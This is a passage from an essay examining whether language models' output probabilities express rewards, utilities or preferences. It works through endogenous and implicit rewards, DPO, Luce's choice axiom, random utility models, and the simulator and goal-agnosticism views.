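*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, points out that this derivation assumes the training data are near-optimal demonstrations by an expert. That may be reasonable for carefully chosen answers, but much less so for a large sample of the internet, which includes spam and wrong homework answers. If a mistake is common in such a sample, the endogenous reward for making it is high.

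Li and colleagues prove two theorems about this reward. According to the first, if the model's log probabilities are always within ε of the expert's, its preferences between pairs of responses differ from the expert's by at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens in a response. This guarantee is weak for long texts. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 1, the largest difference possible, at 200 tokens. The second theorem bounds how far a new policy trained on the endogenous reward falls short of the expert. This bound grows in proportion to H, while the bound for the original model grows with H².

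RM-Bench tests whether a reward agrees with human judgment, using pairs of responses with one marked as better. The endogenous reward picked the better response 70.2% of the time. Three other methods that needed no extra training scored between 44.2% and 64.6% with the same model, and the best of four purpose-built reward models scored 70.1%. The endogenous reward's accuracy was 91.2% on safety questions but only 53.2% on code and 49.4% on pairs classed as hard, where guessing would get 50%. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so these scores don't show how well a base model would do.

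Another experiment by Li and colleagues matters more for whose preferences these are. They put different instructions before the text and measured how well the reward predicted choices in four fields. The reward agreed with 76.9% of the academic choices when the instruction was for academic work, but with only 30.4% of them when it was for entertainment, although the parameters were the same. They present this as a strength, since users can adjust the reward by prompting. It also means that the ranking belongs to the model together with a prompt, much as the wish for rain belongs to the farmer in the text.

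### Where an improvement could come from

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The improvement is puzzling if the model was already optimal for that reward.

Optimizing the reward with the entropy bonus in place gives the same model back, because we derive the reward by assuming that the model is soft-optimal. Li and colleagues similarly say that their procedure would converge immediately if repeated. But their second theorem drops the bonus in the first round. The new policy then maximizes expected reward alone, which means putting all its probability on the most likely response.

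In the running example, always writing "rain" raises the expected log probability from −1.03 to −0.69. By this measure, the new policy beats an expert who samples with the original probabilities, because the expert also values randomness, which the measure doesn't count. The theorem also compares only upper limits on the two shortfalls, and the policy with the smaller limit may still have the larger shortfall.

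Concentrating on likely answers can still be useful. If a model gives the correct answer to a problem more often than it gives any particular wrong answer, it will be right more often by always choosing its most probable answer than by sampling. Li and colleagues show a case where the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. The training may have made the model more reliable without giving it any new aim.

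*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supports this reading. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 example answers, then trained each one further using its own log probabilities as the reward. GPT-4o compared answers from the models before and after this further training, on three sets of instructions. The further-trained models won between 40.3% and 50.6% of the comparisons, so the extra training did nothing or made the answers worse. Because log probabilities are never positive, each extra token lowers the total, and this reward therefore favours short answers.

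Li, Vu and colleagues then tried a different reward, the log probability under the fine-tuned model minus the log probability under a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. This reward is higher for text that became more likely during the second half of fine-tuning. It won between 55.2% and 66.8% of the comparisons. In one wage problem with an overtime rate of 1.2, they changed a correct solution so that it multiplied by 2.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit.

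### Rewards relative to a reference model

The difference between two models' log probabilities has a clear meaning when a developer has trained one from the other with a KL penalty. Call the original model the reference, and write p₀ for its probabilities. The penalty is β times the average of ln p − ln p₀, so the usual post-training objective equals

expected value of (r + β ln p₀) + β × entropy

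This is expected reward plus an entropy bonus, with r + β ln p₀ as the reward and β in place of α. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to the exponential of that sum divided by β, which gives

p = p₀ × exp(r/β) / Z

This distribution is the KL tilt of the reference. Suppose the developer gives "clouds" a reward of 1 and the other words 0, with β at 1. The exponential of 1 is about 2.72, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.2, which add up to about 1.52. Dividing by that total gives about 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. The policy scores about 0.42 on the penalized objective, compared with 0.30 for leaving the model unchanged and −0.20 for always writing "clouds". "Rain" is still two and a half times as likely as "help" because both words have the same reward.

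The training on mathematics used a penalty with a strength of 0.01. If that penalty held the model near its starting point in the usual way, and α was 1, then by the same formula the optimal policy would raise every response's probability to the power of 101 before rescaling. In the running example, "rain" would end up with almost all the probability. Real training stops well short of the optimum but moves toward it.

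Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayesian inference. The reference distribution is the prior, exp(r/β) measures the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. In the example, the prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Evidence that is 2.72 times as likely under "clouds" as under either alternative changes them to 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13.

On this reading, the developer updates a model of text on the assumption that the text is good. Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is a poor way to understand the procedure, since maximizing reward without the penalty ruins the model, while other methods that only reduce a divergence work well. They write that calling the procedure reinforcement learning is "just a redescription" that holds for one particular choice of reward. That reward includes the model's own log probability, so the reward for a word changes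 whenever the policy does. They acknowledge that their Bayesian account also has gaps. For example, it doesn't explain why expected reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence during training.

The arithmetic is the same whether the result is a belief or a preference, so we can't use it to decide between them. But if we know the reference and the trained model, we can calculate the reward. The logarithm of p/p₀ is about 0.58 for "clouds" and −0.42 for each of the other two words. The difference is 1, the amount the developer added.

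Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this. Developers usually train a separate reward model on pairs of responses that human raters have compared, and then train the language model on its scores. With DPO, they instead define a response's reward as β × ln(p/p₀), called the implicit reward, and adjust the language model until this reward predicts the raters' choices. The unknown Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. A difference of 1 in reward predicts that a rater will choose the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time.

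### Why implicit rewards generalize poorly

If training has given a model a preference for agreeing with people, the preference should survive a change of wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on small models in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing with it, then trained two kinds of reward model to reward agreement. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit one uses the log ratio.

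The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of the pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The implicit models almost always ranked the paraphrased disagreement above the paraphrased agreement.

Razin and colleagues explain this by what a training step changes. A step on an explicit model raises the score of other responses with similar internal representations, which tend to reflect meaning, whereas a step on an implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, a different word that would fit in the same place can lose probability even if it means the same thing.

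The gap was smaller with ordinary data. After training on a general collection of rated chat responses, the explicit models ranked 75.2% of new pairs correctly and the implicit ones 64.6%. When the responses were paraphrased or translated, the explicit models scored 66.5% and the implicit ones 60.2%. But on mathematics and code, which were new to both, the implicit models did better, scoring 72.0% to the explicit models' 62.1%. Sensitivity to wording therefore explains only part of the difference between them, and Razin and colleagues leave the rest as an open question.

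They also showed that a model can assign text a high implicit reward without being likely to write it. They trained models to recognize routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models picked the valid route 99.3% of the time but couldn't produce a single one. Training can multiply the probability of a correct answer many times and still leave it tiny. The model then almost never gives the response with the highest implicit reward, so the two ways of reading a preference from the probabilities give different results.

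### Whether the reward adds anything to the probabilities

The best argument for calling log probability a reward comes from Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*. They ask what properties a reward would need if every probability distribution had one. It should be a real number, add up over combined events, and be higher for more probable events. Probabilities multiply over combined events, and the logarithm is the function that turns multiplication into addition.

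*An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) illustrates the second condition with a breakfast example, in which the utility of coffee and a croissant should equal the utility of the coffee plus that of the croissant given the coffee, apart from a constant. Under these conditions, log probability is the only possible reward, up to its scale and that constant.

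The argument depends mainly on the condition that more probable events are more desirable. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* assumes a decision-maker who is free to choose the probabilities and would naturally give better options a higher probability. But a doctor who expects a relapse and works to prevent it gives the worse outcome a higher probability. The argument therefore works only if a language model's probabilities are like the decision-maker's choices rather than the doctor's predictions, which is much of what it is supposed to establish.

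A second argument starts from post-training. Few people would object to saying that a model trained to the optimum of a penalized reward maximizes that objective. The same objective can be written as the reward r + β ln p₀ plus an entropy bonus, where β ln p₀ comes from the base model. If the trained model counts as maximizing r, it may seem arbitrary to exclude β ln p₀.

But the developer wrote down or trained r separately, and could have chosen another r for the same base model, whereas we obtained ln p₀ by taking the logarithm of the base model's own probabilities. If the base model had given "rain", "clouds" and "help" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it would have been just as optimal for the logarithms of those numbers. Even a distribution filled in at random would be optimal in this way, as long as no probability was zero. As with Shah's utility function, we can't use this reward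 to predict what the model does with the bride's prompt until we have looked up what it does there.

On RM-Bench, the log probabilities predicted human judgments that were not used to calculate them, which shows that likely text is often text that people approve of. This isn't a counterexample, because an accurate record of how often good writers use each phrase would also predict human judgments, and we wouldn't conclude that the record preferred anything.

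A reward relative to a reference model can be more informative because it shows what training changed. In the example, the log ratios show that "clouds" gained a full point on both alternatives. We can compare this gain with the reward the developer intended and check whether "clouds" also gains a point after other prompts. If it does, one short rule that could have turned out to be false describes a change in thousands of distributions. The comparison also works between models from different developers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference between the log probabilities of Llama and Gemma models as a relative reward. Reward models built on the two families differ in how they score words about agency (roughly, getting things done) and communion (roughly, getting along with others), and the same split appears in the base models' log probabilities.

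Any two distributions have a relative reward, which is the log ratio of their probabilities, so its existence is no more informative than the existence of a utility function. Only a pattern in it is informative. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* also reports that very improbable tokens cause problems. If one model gives a token a chance of one in a million and the other gives it one in a hundred million, the log ratio is 4.6, even though neither model will ever write the token in practice. A change produced by training also need not amount to a desire. For example, fine-tuning on badly spelled letters would produce a high relative reward for bad spelling.

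The reward that a base model maximizes depends on which reference distribution we choose. If the reference gives every text the same probability, the KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a constant, and the reward for a text is the log probability that the model gives it. If the reference is the data distribution, a perfectly trained base model has a reward of zero for every text, because the two distributions are identical. Real base models are imperfect, so their reward relative to the data distribution is not exactly zero, and researchers can measure whether it has any pattern.

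## The view that output probabilities reveal utilities

People don't always make the same choice from the same options. A commuter may take the bus on most mornings and drive on the others, and transport economists often see only how many people do each. Economists have standard methods for inferring utilities from such frequencies. The most common one uses the softmax function, which is also the last step in a language model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that the match is exact and that we can treat a model's logits as its utilities. On this account, the chooser always takes whatever seems best at the moment, but how good each option seems varies. Its choices can therefore be random even if it doesn't value randomness.

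### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that connects choices from different menus. Write p(a, A) for the probability of choosing option a from menu A, and let B be a smaller menu that contains a and lies within A. The axiom is

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A)

where p(B, A) is the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in B. If a restaurant's customers obey the axiom, we can treat them as first deciding whether to have fish and then picking the sole as often as they would if the restaurant served only fish.

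The softmax follows in two steps. Let A be the largest menu, suppose every option in it has some chance, and call p(a, A) the weight of a. Dividing both sides of the axiom by p(B, A) shows that the probability of a in any smaller menu is its weight divided by the total weight of that menu. This is the Luce choice rule. If v(a) is the logarithm of the weight, the rule becomes

p(a, B) = exp(v(a)) / sum of exp(v(b)) over all b in B

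The odds between two options are the same in every menu that contains both, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The axiom yields the weights, but it doesn't require us to take their logarithms. Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, points out that constant odds are equally compatible with many other formulas. We could say that the utilities of "rain", "clouds" and "help" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which makes the gap between "rain" and "clouds" twice the gap between "clouds" and "help". With logarithms, the ranking is the same but the gaps are 0.51 and 0.41. Breitmoser therefore separates choice utility, whatever number makes the formula fit, from the true utility that a person gets from an option. Equating them requires further assumptions, one of which is that the labels and order of the options make no difference. He reports that people in experiments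 routinely violate this assumption.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that a chooser satisfies Luce's axiom exactly when it behaves as if it first discarded every option that isn't best according to some fixed preference, then used weights to break the tie among the rest. A softmax gives every token some probability, so it discards nothing. On this reading, the fixed preference ranks all the tokens equally, and probabilities such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 only describe how the tie is broken. To infer a ranking from the frequencies, we have to treat the less frequent choices as the result of noise.

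### Utility plus noise

In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the idea in 1927 for choices between two options, using normally distributed noise. If the noise instead has a standard Gumbel distribution, which has a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are a softmax of the utilities. The probability that standard Gumbel noise falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

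Suppose every option has an alarm clock and the chooser takes the option whose clock rings first. At any instant, each clock that hasn't rung has a chance of ringing in proportion to its weight. So whenever the first ring comes, the probability that it comes from a particular clock is that clock's share of the total weight, which is Luce's rule.

Each option's score is minus the logarithm of its ringing time, so the option whose clock rings first has the highest score. A clock with weight w rings at time E/w, where E is the random ringing time of a clock with weight 1, so its score is ln w − ln E. The first term, ln w, is the utility v. The second, −ln E, is below x when E is above exp(−x), which has probability exp(−exp(−x)), the Gumbel formula. Choosing the option with the highest score is therefore the same as adding Gumbel noise to the utilities and choosing the largest sum, which gives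 the softmax probabilities.

Gumbel and normal noise are hard to tell apart when there are only two options. Suppose one option is chosen over a rival 76% of the time, and then a second rival, exactly as good as the first, is added. With Gumbel noise, the better option's odds relative to each rival stay at about 3.2 to 1, and it is now chosen 61% of the time. With normal noise, the odds rise to about 3.5 to 1, and it is chosen 63% of the time. John Yellott proved in 1977 that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise keeps the odds constant when options are added.

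For the drought prompt, Luce's rule gives utilities of −0.69 for "rain", −1.20 for "clouds" and −1.61 for "help". As with logits, only the differences matter, so we can add 1.61 to each and get 0.92, 0.41 and 0. On the random utility reading, "help" appears in a fifth of samples because noise sometimes makes its utility the highest of the three. The unit of utility is arbitrary, as it was for rewards and α. Buchanan and Foster hold the logits fixed and treat temperature as the scale of the noise.

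Proponents of this view also see an advantage over studies of people. An economist has to assume a distribution for the noise before estimating a shopper's utilities, whereas a researcher with access to an open model can read the logits directly. But calling those logits utilities is still an interpretation. Some sampling programs add Gumbel noise to each logit and take the largest, while others draw a single random number and look up the word it matches. If "rain" has a probability of one half, both methods write it half the time, so a random utility model can fit the output well even if nothing inside compares noisy utilities.

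### Why one menu proves nothing

Any single distribution fits some random utility model. Imagine a population in which 50% of people rank "rain" first, 30% rank "clouds" first and 20% rank "help" first. If we draw one person at random and let them choose, we get the probabilities in the example. A broken model that wrote "help" nine times out of ten would fit just as well, with a population in which 90% of people rank "help" first.

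It may be more natural to read a base model's output probabilities as describing a population. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares pretrained models to a random dictatorship, a voting procedure that picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. The voters are the people who wrote the training text, and those who wrote more are more likely to be picked. None of these writers needs to have utilities of 0.92, 0.41 and 0.

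Random utility models rule out some combinations of choice probabilities once we compare several menus. If we add "thunder" to the three options, the share of "rain" can't go up, because anyone who ranks "rain" first among the four also ranks it first among the original three. Economists call this condition regularity. It is the only restriction when there are three options in total, but with more options there are others, which Block and Marschak described in 1960.

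For example, suppose "rain" gets 60% against "clouds" alone, 40% when "help" is added, and 40% when "thunder" is added instead. If these shares come from a population of people with fixed rankings, 60% of them rank "rain" above "clouds". This group includes the 20% of the population who switch to "help" when it is added and the 20% who switch to "thunder". Adding both words can therefore take at most 40 points from "rain", leaving it with at least 20%. A share of 10% would satisfy regularity but would not fit any such population. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that satisfying the full set of such inequalities is also sufficient for some population of rankings to produce the choices.

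### Two ways of changing a language model's menu

We can make a smaller menu for a language model by deleting tokens from its output and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If we delete "help", the probabilities of "rain" and "clouds" become 0.5/0.8 and 0.3/0.8, or 0.625 and 0.375. The odds are still five to three, as Luce's axiom requires. But rescaling preserves the odds in any distribution, because dividing two numbers by the same total doesn't change their ratio. Luce's axiom is the ordinary rule for conditional probability, so any program that applies that rule satisfies it.

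Even deletion can break Luce's rule if whether a token is deleted depends on the other tokens. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) discusses a drinker who never chooses soda when wine is available but sometimes chooses it over beer. Luce's rule can't describe her, because never choosing soda over wine gives soda a weight of zero, which means she could never choose it over beer either. In one of the paper's repairs to the rule, an option drops out when another has more than a certain multiple of its weight. A decoding setting called min-p sampling does this to tokens. If it discards every token with less than half the probability of the top one, "help" never appears when "rain" is available, but appears 40% of the time if we first remove "rain". The decoder's setting causes this pattern, not the model's tastes.

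The other way is to name different options in the prompt. The network computes new logits for "Did the farmer pray for rain or clouds?" and "Did the farmer pray for rain, clouds or help?" because they are different texts, and the softmax does not keep the odds between "rain" and "clouds" the same in both. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat constant odds as automatic within a prompt but as a real test across prompts, and the models they studied did not fully pass it. Two other studies tested random utility models more broadly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) rejects fixed scores plus independent noise in nearly all its cases, while *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) finds smaller departures from random utility in DeepSeek V4 Flash than in GPT-6 Luna.

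### The similarity problem

Violating Luce's rule isn't always a defect. Suppose half the people who answer a question agree and half disagree, and a transcriber writes every agreement as "yes". A model of these transcripts gives "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each. Another transcriber writes down the exact words, and half of those who agree say "yeah" instead of "yes". A model of the new transcripts gives "yes" a probability of one quarter and "no" one half, so the ratio between them has changed, which violates Luce's rule, even though people's opinions are the same.

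| | "yes" | "yeah" | "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before "yeah" is an option | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| Luce's rule, equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faithful prediction of the speakers | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Faithful prediction, with "yeah" deleted | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |

If "yeah" is as common as "yes" when both are available, Luce's rule must give them the same weight. Since "yes" and "no" also had the same weight, each of the three words gets a probability of one third. But adding "yeah" doesn't change how often speakers disagree, so a model that predicts them well leaves "no" at one half and splits the other half between "yes" and "yeah". The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce in 1960. As *Debreu's choice model* explains, if a town with a blue bus adds a red one that is otherwise identical, the share of people who drive should stay the same, while the blue bus should lose half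 its passengers.

Someone who reads log probabilities as utilities would conclude that the utility of "yes" has fallen by 0.69 relative to "no", although no speaker has changed their mind. Deleting "yeah" from the model's output and rescaling moves two thirds of its probability to "no", even though the people who say "yeah" would all have said "yes". Blocking the word because it sounded too casual would therefore make the model output "no" more often.

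The faithful prediction still fits a random utility model, since it comes from a population of speakers with definite inclinations. But it breaks Luce's rule because the noise isn't independent. A speaker inclined to say "yes" on some occasion is also inclined to say "yeah".

Breitmoser finds that the evidence against constant odds in human choice comes mostly from experiments designed around similar options. Similar options are common in text because a vocabulary contains many synonyms, abbreviations and alternative spellings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows that this affects how researchers score multiple-choice tests. If the right answer is "computer", some of its probability goes to "PC", which may not be on the list, so a wrong answer can score higher. The paper's correction divides each answer's probability given the question by its probability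 in that kind of task without the question. An answer that the question makes five times as likely then beats one that it makes twice as likely, even if the second is the more common phrase. The correction still treats synonyms as separate options. To combine them, someone has to decide which strings mean the same thing, because the distribution over strings doesn't specify this.

### Separating utility from habit

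People also choose things because they are used to them. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2022), in *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery*, study a softmax that allows for this, in which the probability of choosing a is proportional to

exp(u(a)/λ + α(a))

Here u is utility, λ is the amount of noise, and α is a default tendency towards the option. (The KL tilt has the same form, with the developer's reward as u, β as λ and the reference model's log probability as α.) They apply it to choices under time pressure. A shopper with no time to think goes by habit, or by obvious features such as price and brand. With more time, the shopper reads the label to learn where the food comes from and what is in it. More time lowers λ. With no time, λ is infinite and the choice depends only on α. As time becomes unlimited, λ approaches zero and only the options with the highest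 utility are chosen.

The logarithm of the odds of a against b is then

(u(a) − u(b))/λ + α(a) − α(b)

and a single distribution gives only the total. For "rain" against "help" the total is 0.92. With λ at 1, this could be a utility difference of 0.92 and no default, or a default of 0.92 and complete indifference. It could also be a default of 1.92 in favour of "rain" and a utility difference of 1 in favour of "help", in which case the chooser prefers the word it writes less often.

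Varying the time available for a choice can separate the effect of utility from that of the default. Suppose a shopper who has to grab a packet of biscuits at once takes the usual brand 80% of the time and a new brand 20%. With ten seconds to decide, the shopper takes the new brand 35% of the time. The log odds for the new brand rise by 0.77, from −1.39 to −0.62. Since the default is the same in both cases, the rise must come from utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore count the new brand as preferred, even though the shopper still usually buys the old one.

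This inference has the merit of being testable. If thinking for five seconds shifts the odds more for one pair of products than for another, then thinking for ten seconds must do so too. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the formula holds if and only if this condition holds, along with Luce's axiom and some technical assumptions at every deadline. The formula would not fit shoppers whose second thoughts kept reversing their first ones. Even when the formula fits, α may include what the shopper already knows about the brands as well as habit.

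### What could vary in a language model

Temperature is a poor counterpart to time pressure. It scales the noise, but it does so by dividing the whole logit, including any default tendency that contributes to it. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log odds of "rain" against "help" from 0.92 to 0.46, whether they came from utility, habit or both. At a very high temperature all tokens become almost equally likely, whereas a hurried shopper falls back on the usual brand. Buchanan and Foster note that varying the temperature adds nothing to what they can learn about utilities.

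Swapping the labels works better, at least against language models' frequent habit of favouring an option because of its position in a list. Suppose a model picks a certain investment 70% of the time when it is option A and 40% of the time when it is option B. The log odds are 0.85 and −0.41. Their average, 0.22, is the effect of the investment itself, and the 0.63 on either side is the effect of its position. Without the position effect, the model would pick the investment about 55% of the time. Buchanan and Foster cancel position effects in this way or estimate them as a constant. The procedure doesn't remove a habit tied to the option itself, such as a tendency to write a famous company's name, because that habit moves with the option.

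A closer counterpart is the strength of the KL penalty, β. A developer could train several copies of a base model on the same reward with different values of β. In the earlier example, where "clouds" had a reward of 1 and "rain" had 0, the base model's log odds for "clouds" against "rain" are −0.51. At the optimum they would be −0.01 with β at 2, 0.49 with β at 1, and 1.49 with β at 0.5. Plotted against 1/β, these values form a straight line whose slope is the difference in reward and whose intercept is the base model's log odds. This cleanly separates utility from habit, but it counts everything the base model contributes as habit.

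For models trained to reason before answering, reasoning length is the closest equivalent to thinking time. A researcher could ask for an answer immediately, after a hundred tokens, and after a thousand, and check whether the odds move consistently. The result would be hard to interpret for a base model. If the intervening text happens to argue for "clouds", "clouds" becomes a more likely conclusion because authors usually conclude what they have argued for.

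### Whether word frequencies are choices

Economists who treat preferences as patterns of choice judge a utility function by whether it predicts choices from new menus, not by whether it matches something inside the chooser. Buchanan and Foster describe each investment by its expected return and its risk, and they estimate how much return a model gives up to avoid risk. If that estimate predicts choices between investments the model hasn't seen before, it serves the same purpose as it would for a human investor. People also often choose differently when they face the same options twice, yet economists don't conclude that people have no preferences, so an economist could fairly ask why we should hold a language model to a higher standard.

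This argument has force, and it avoids the triviality problem because a single number that has to fit many menus can easily turn out to be wrong. But it applies only to prompts that offer options and ask for a choice, and most text does neither. When people write that a farmer prayed for rain, they are usually not choosing "rain" over "help", and the frequency of "rain" reflects what farmers pray for and how people write about it.

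The same mathematics applies to frequencies that don't come from choices. Suppose that in some town 50% of winter days are dry, 30% are wet and 20% are snowy. If we leave out the snowy days, the odds of dry against wet are still five to three, so the weather record satisfies Luce's axiom. The logarithms of the frequencies are then the town's utilities for the three kinds of weather, and Gumbel noise accounts for the variation from day to day, but nobody would infer that the town prefers dry weather. Breitmoser makes a related point about human choice, that once the odds are constant, the important assumption is that a random utility model applies at all.

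An economist could accept this and say that "utility" is just a name for the logarithm of a frequency. In that case, a utility difference of 0.92 between "rain" and "help" means only that one word is two and a half times as common as the other, which we already knew. The investment prompts are a better case, but the letter "A" might still be the model's estimate of what a cautious financial adviser would write next. One could test this by putting the same investments into a gambler's diary. If the estimated risk aversion disappears, the model was predicting the adviser's risk aversion.

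## The view that a predictor has no preferences about the world

Several writers on AI hold that a model trained only to predict text has no preferences, at least about the world outside the text, although the characters it produces can have them. For example, if a model completes a financial adviser's letter with the safe investment and a gambler's diary with the risky one, it seems natural to call the adviser cautious and the gambler incautious, but odd to call the model either.

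### The rule and the characters

The best-known statement of the view is *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a woman reaching for her coffee, and nobody infers from her wanting coffee that the laws want it too. The essay likewise distinguishes the trained model, which it calls a simulator, from the people and things that appear in the model's output, which it calls simulacra.

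According to janus, people who worked on game-playing systems had no reason to separate the policy from the agent, because the policy was the agent. With a language model, the policy is distinct from the characters it produces. A single story can contain a smuggler and a customs officer with opposite aims, and the same parameters produce both. A character disappears when the scene ends. A model will also write the failure of a villain's plan if such stories usually go that way, which is hard to explain if the model wants what the villain wants.

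The essay generalizes this as the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims and any degree of skill up to the model's own limit. For example, a model that gets better at predicting bad chess players will reproduce their blunders more accurately. If the thesis is right, we can't infer a model's aims from those of the characters it simulates.

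It doesn't follow that the model has no aims. An actor can play a smuggler one night and a customs officer the next, and still have wishes of her own. The writer Gwern has suggested that people who use these models for long enough come to see an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replies that there is no evidence for this extra agent, and that one could equally call physics an agent that cares only about obeying its own laws. This reply seems fair, but the comparison with physics can't settle whether the model has aims, because we already know what the laws of physics contain, while a trained network is a complicated mechanism that could contain many things.

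### An objective that names a distribution

*Simulators* also claims that developers can specify some aims with a target distribution that they couldn't specify with a utility function. Suppose they want a program that writes "rain" half the time, "clouds" 30% of the time and "help" 20% of the time. No utilities for the three words will single out that mixture, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. With log loss, the developers only have to supply text in which the words have those frequencies.

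People can also ask a model for irrational or inconsistent behaviour by supplying examples of it. As janus points out, a model trained to predict text spreads its probability when it is uncertain, whereas a utility maximizer isn't supposed to behave more randomly for that reason.

No utility function over individual words can make a mixture of words the only best choice, but a utility function over whole distributions can. For example, if we set each distribution's utility to minus its KL divergence from the data, the intended mixture is the only best choice. However, this utility function ranks ways of answering a prompt. It doesn't rank states of the world, such as whether it rains.

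janus grants that everything is trivially a utility maximizer, and objects only that a utility function poorly summarizes what a language model has learned. The training text records people with incompatible aims, most of whom pursue them imperfectly. It also contains details that nobody's aims explain, such as the year in a timestamp. janus compares this to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Some patterns on the grid behave a little like agents, but the rule governs every pattern and includes no goals.

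The comparison with the Game of Life makes the predictor look somewhat simpler than it is. The Game of Life has a rule that fits in a few lines, while the only known rule that reproduces a language model's output is the network itself, with all its parameters. Still, adding a goal about the world to the description of a good predictor makes the description longer without making it more accurate.

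### Goal agnosticism

The pseudonymous writer porby has tried to turn the view into a definition. In his essay *FAQ*, he calls a system goal agnostic if it meets two conditions. The first is that a random sample of its behaviour is extremely unlikely to be that of a dangerous optimizer. The second is that it cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about states of the external world, and is best described as an agent that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but values only the mapping from inputs to outputs.

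porby doesn't deny that a predictor has a utility function. He imagines being asked whether further training would push such a system into more coherent goals, and answers that it is already coherent. An observer who assumed that it cared about the weather would think it was working against itself when it favoured rain in one text and sunshine in the next. But its values concern only which output goes with which input, and by that standard it is doing perfectly. Grace's argument about pressure towards coherence would then not apply to it.

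An unconditional preference is one a system has whatever its input. To illustrate, porby imagines a machine with a switch. One position runs InertBot, which does nothing, and the other runs DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The combined machine has no unconditional preferences about the world, because what it tries to do depends on the switch. He thinks of a language model's prompt as a switch with an enormous number of positions, very few of which select anything like DevilBot.

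The two-position machine is his deliberately bad case, and it fails his safety condition. But it also shows how little the preference condition requires, because the machine has very definite preferences once somebody flips the switch. Whether a system is goal agnostic therefore depends on what we count as part of it. If a thermostat's dial jams at 20 degrees, the thermostat has a preferred temperature that it didn't have when the dial worked. Similarly, a base model may have no unconditional preferences while the same model with a fixed prompt has some.

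### Chess and antichess

In antichess, a player wins by losing all of his pieces. porby supposes that a model learns to predict one player of ordinary chess and one of antichess. Early in training, it may predict that the chess player will give away his queen, as the antichess player would. The chess player doesn't, so the training loss is high and training makes that prediction less likely in chess. In antichess the same prediction is correct, and training strengthens it. The model ends up predicting that the queen will be given away in antichess and kept in chess, so no single ranking of positions with and without the queen fits its predictions in both games.

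Conditional behaviour can still come from an unconditional preference, though. The walker in the earlier example takes an umbrella only if rain is likely, but has the same utilities in both cases. A woman who is good at both games gives away her queen in one and guards it in the other because she wants to win. The single preference "win whichever game this is" fits both players in the training data, so if they were the only two, we could still attribute a preference about the world to the predictor.

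More varied training data is needed to rule out the explanation that the model wants to win. porby adds go, then every other game, then players at every level of skill, then everything else that people write, and finally computer programs and records of physical experiments. A wish to win can't explain why the model accurately predicts a beginner's blunders. After enough additions, the only preference that fits all the data is something like "produce whatever would come next here", which is a preference about the mapping from input to output.

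He argues that an unconditional preference must be shared by every agent the model predicts, so each new agent can remove shared preferences but never add one.

| Person added | Ranking | Preferences shared so far |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | rain, clouds, sun | rain over clouds, rain over sun, clouds over sun |
| Gardener | rain, sun, clouds | rain over clouds, rain over sun |
| Painter | clouds, rain, sun | rain over sun |
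| Bride | sun, clouds, rain | none |

Four people are enough to leave nothing in common, and a large corpus has millions of authors and even more characters.

The argument works well against unanimous preferences, but a model could have a tendency that most of its sources share. If nine writers in ten hope for rain, and a prompt doesn't reveal who is writing, a good predictor will mostly write "rain". A defender could answer that this is simply accurate, and that the tendency vanishes when the prompt identifies the writer as the bride. That seems right for weather, but less clearly so for things that almost everybody wants, such as avoiding pain. porby accepts that a predictor of all humans might keep whatever preferences all humans share, in which case it would not be strictly goal agnostic. Fiction helps his case, since it contains characters who want almost anything.

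The argument also covers only preferences that come from the people in the data, but a model could in principle have a preference that none of those people has.

### Predictors and agents that predict

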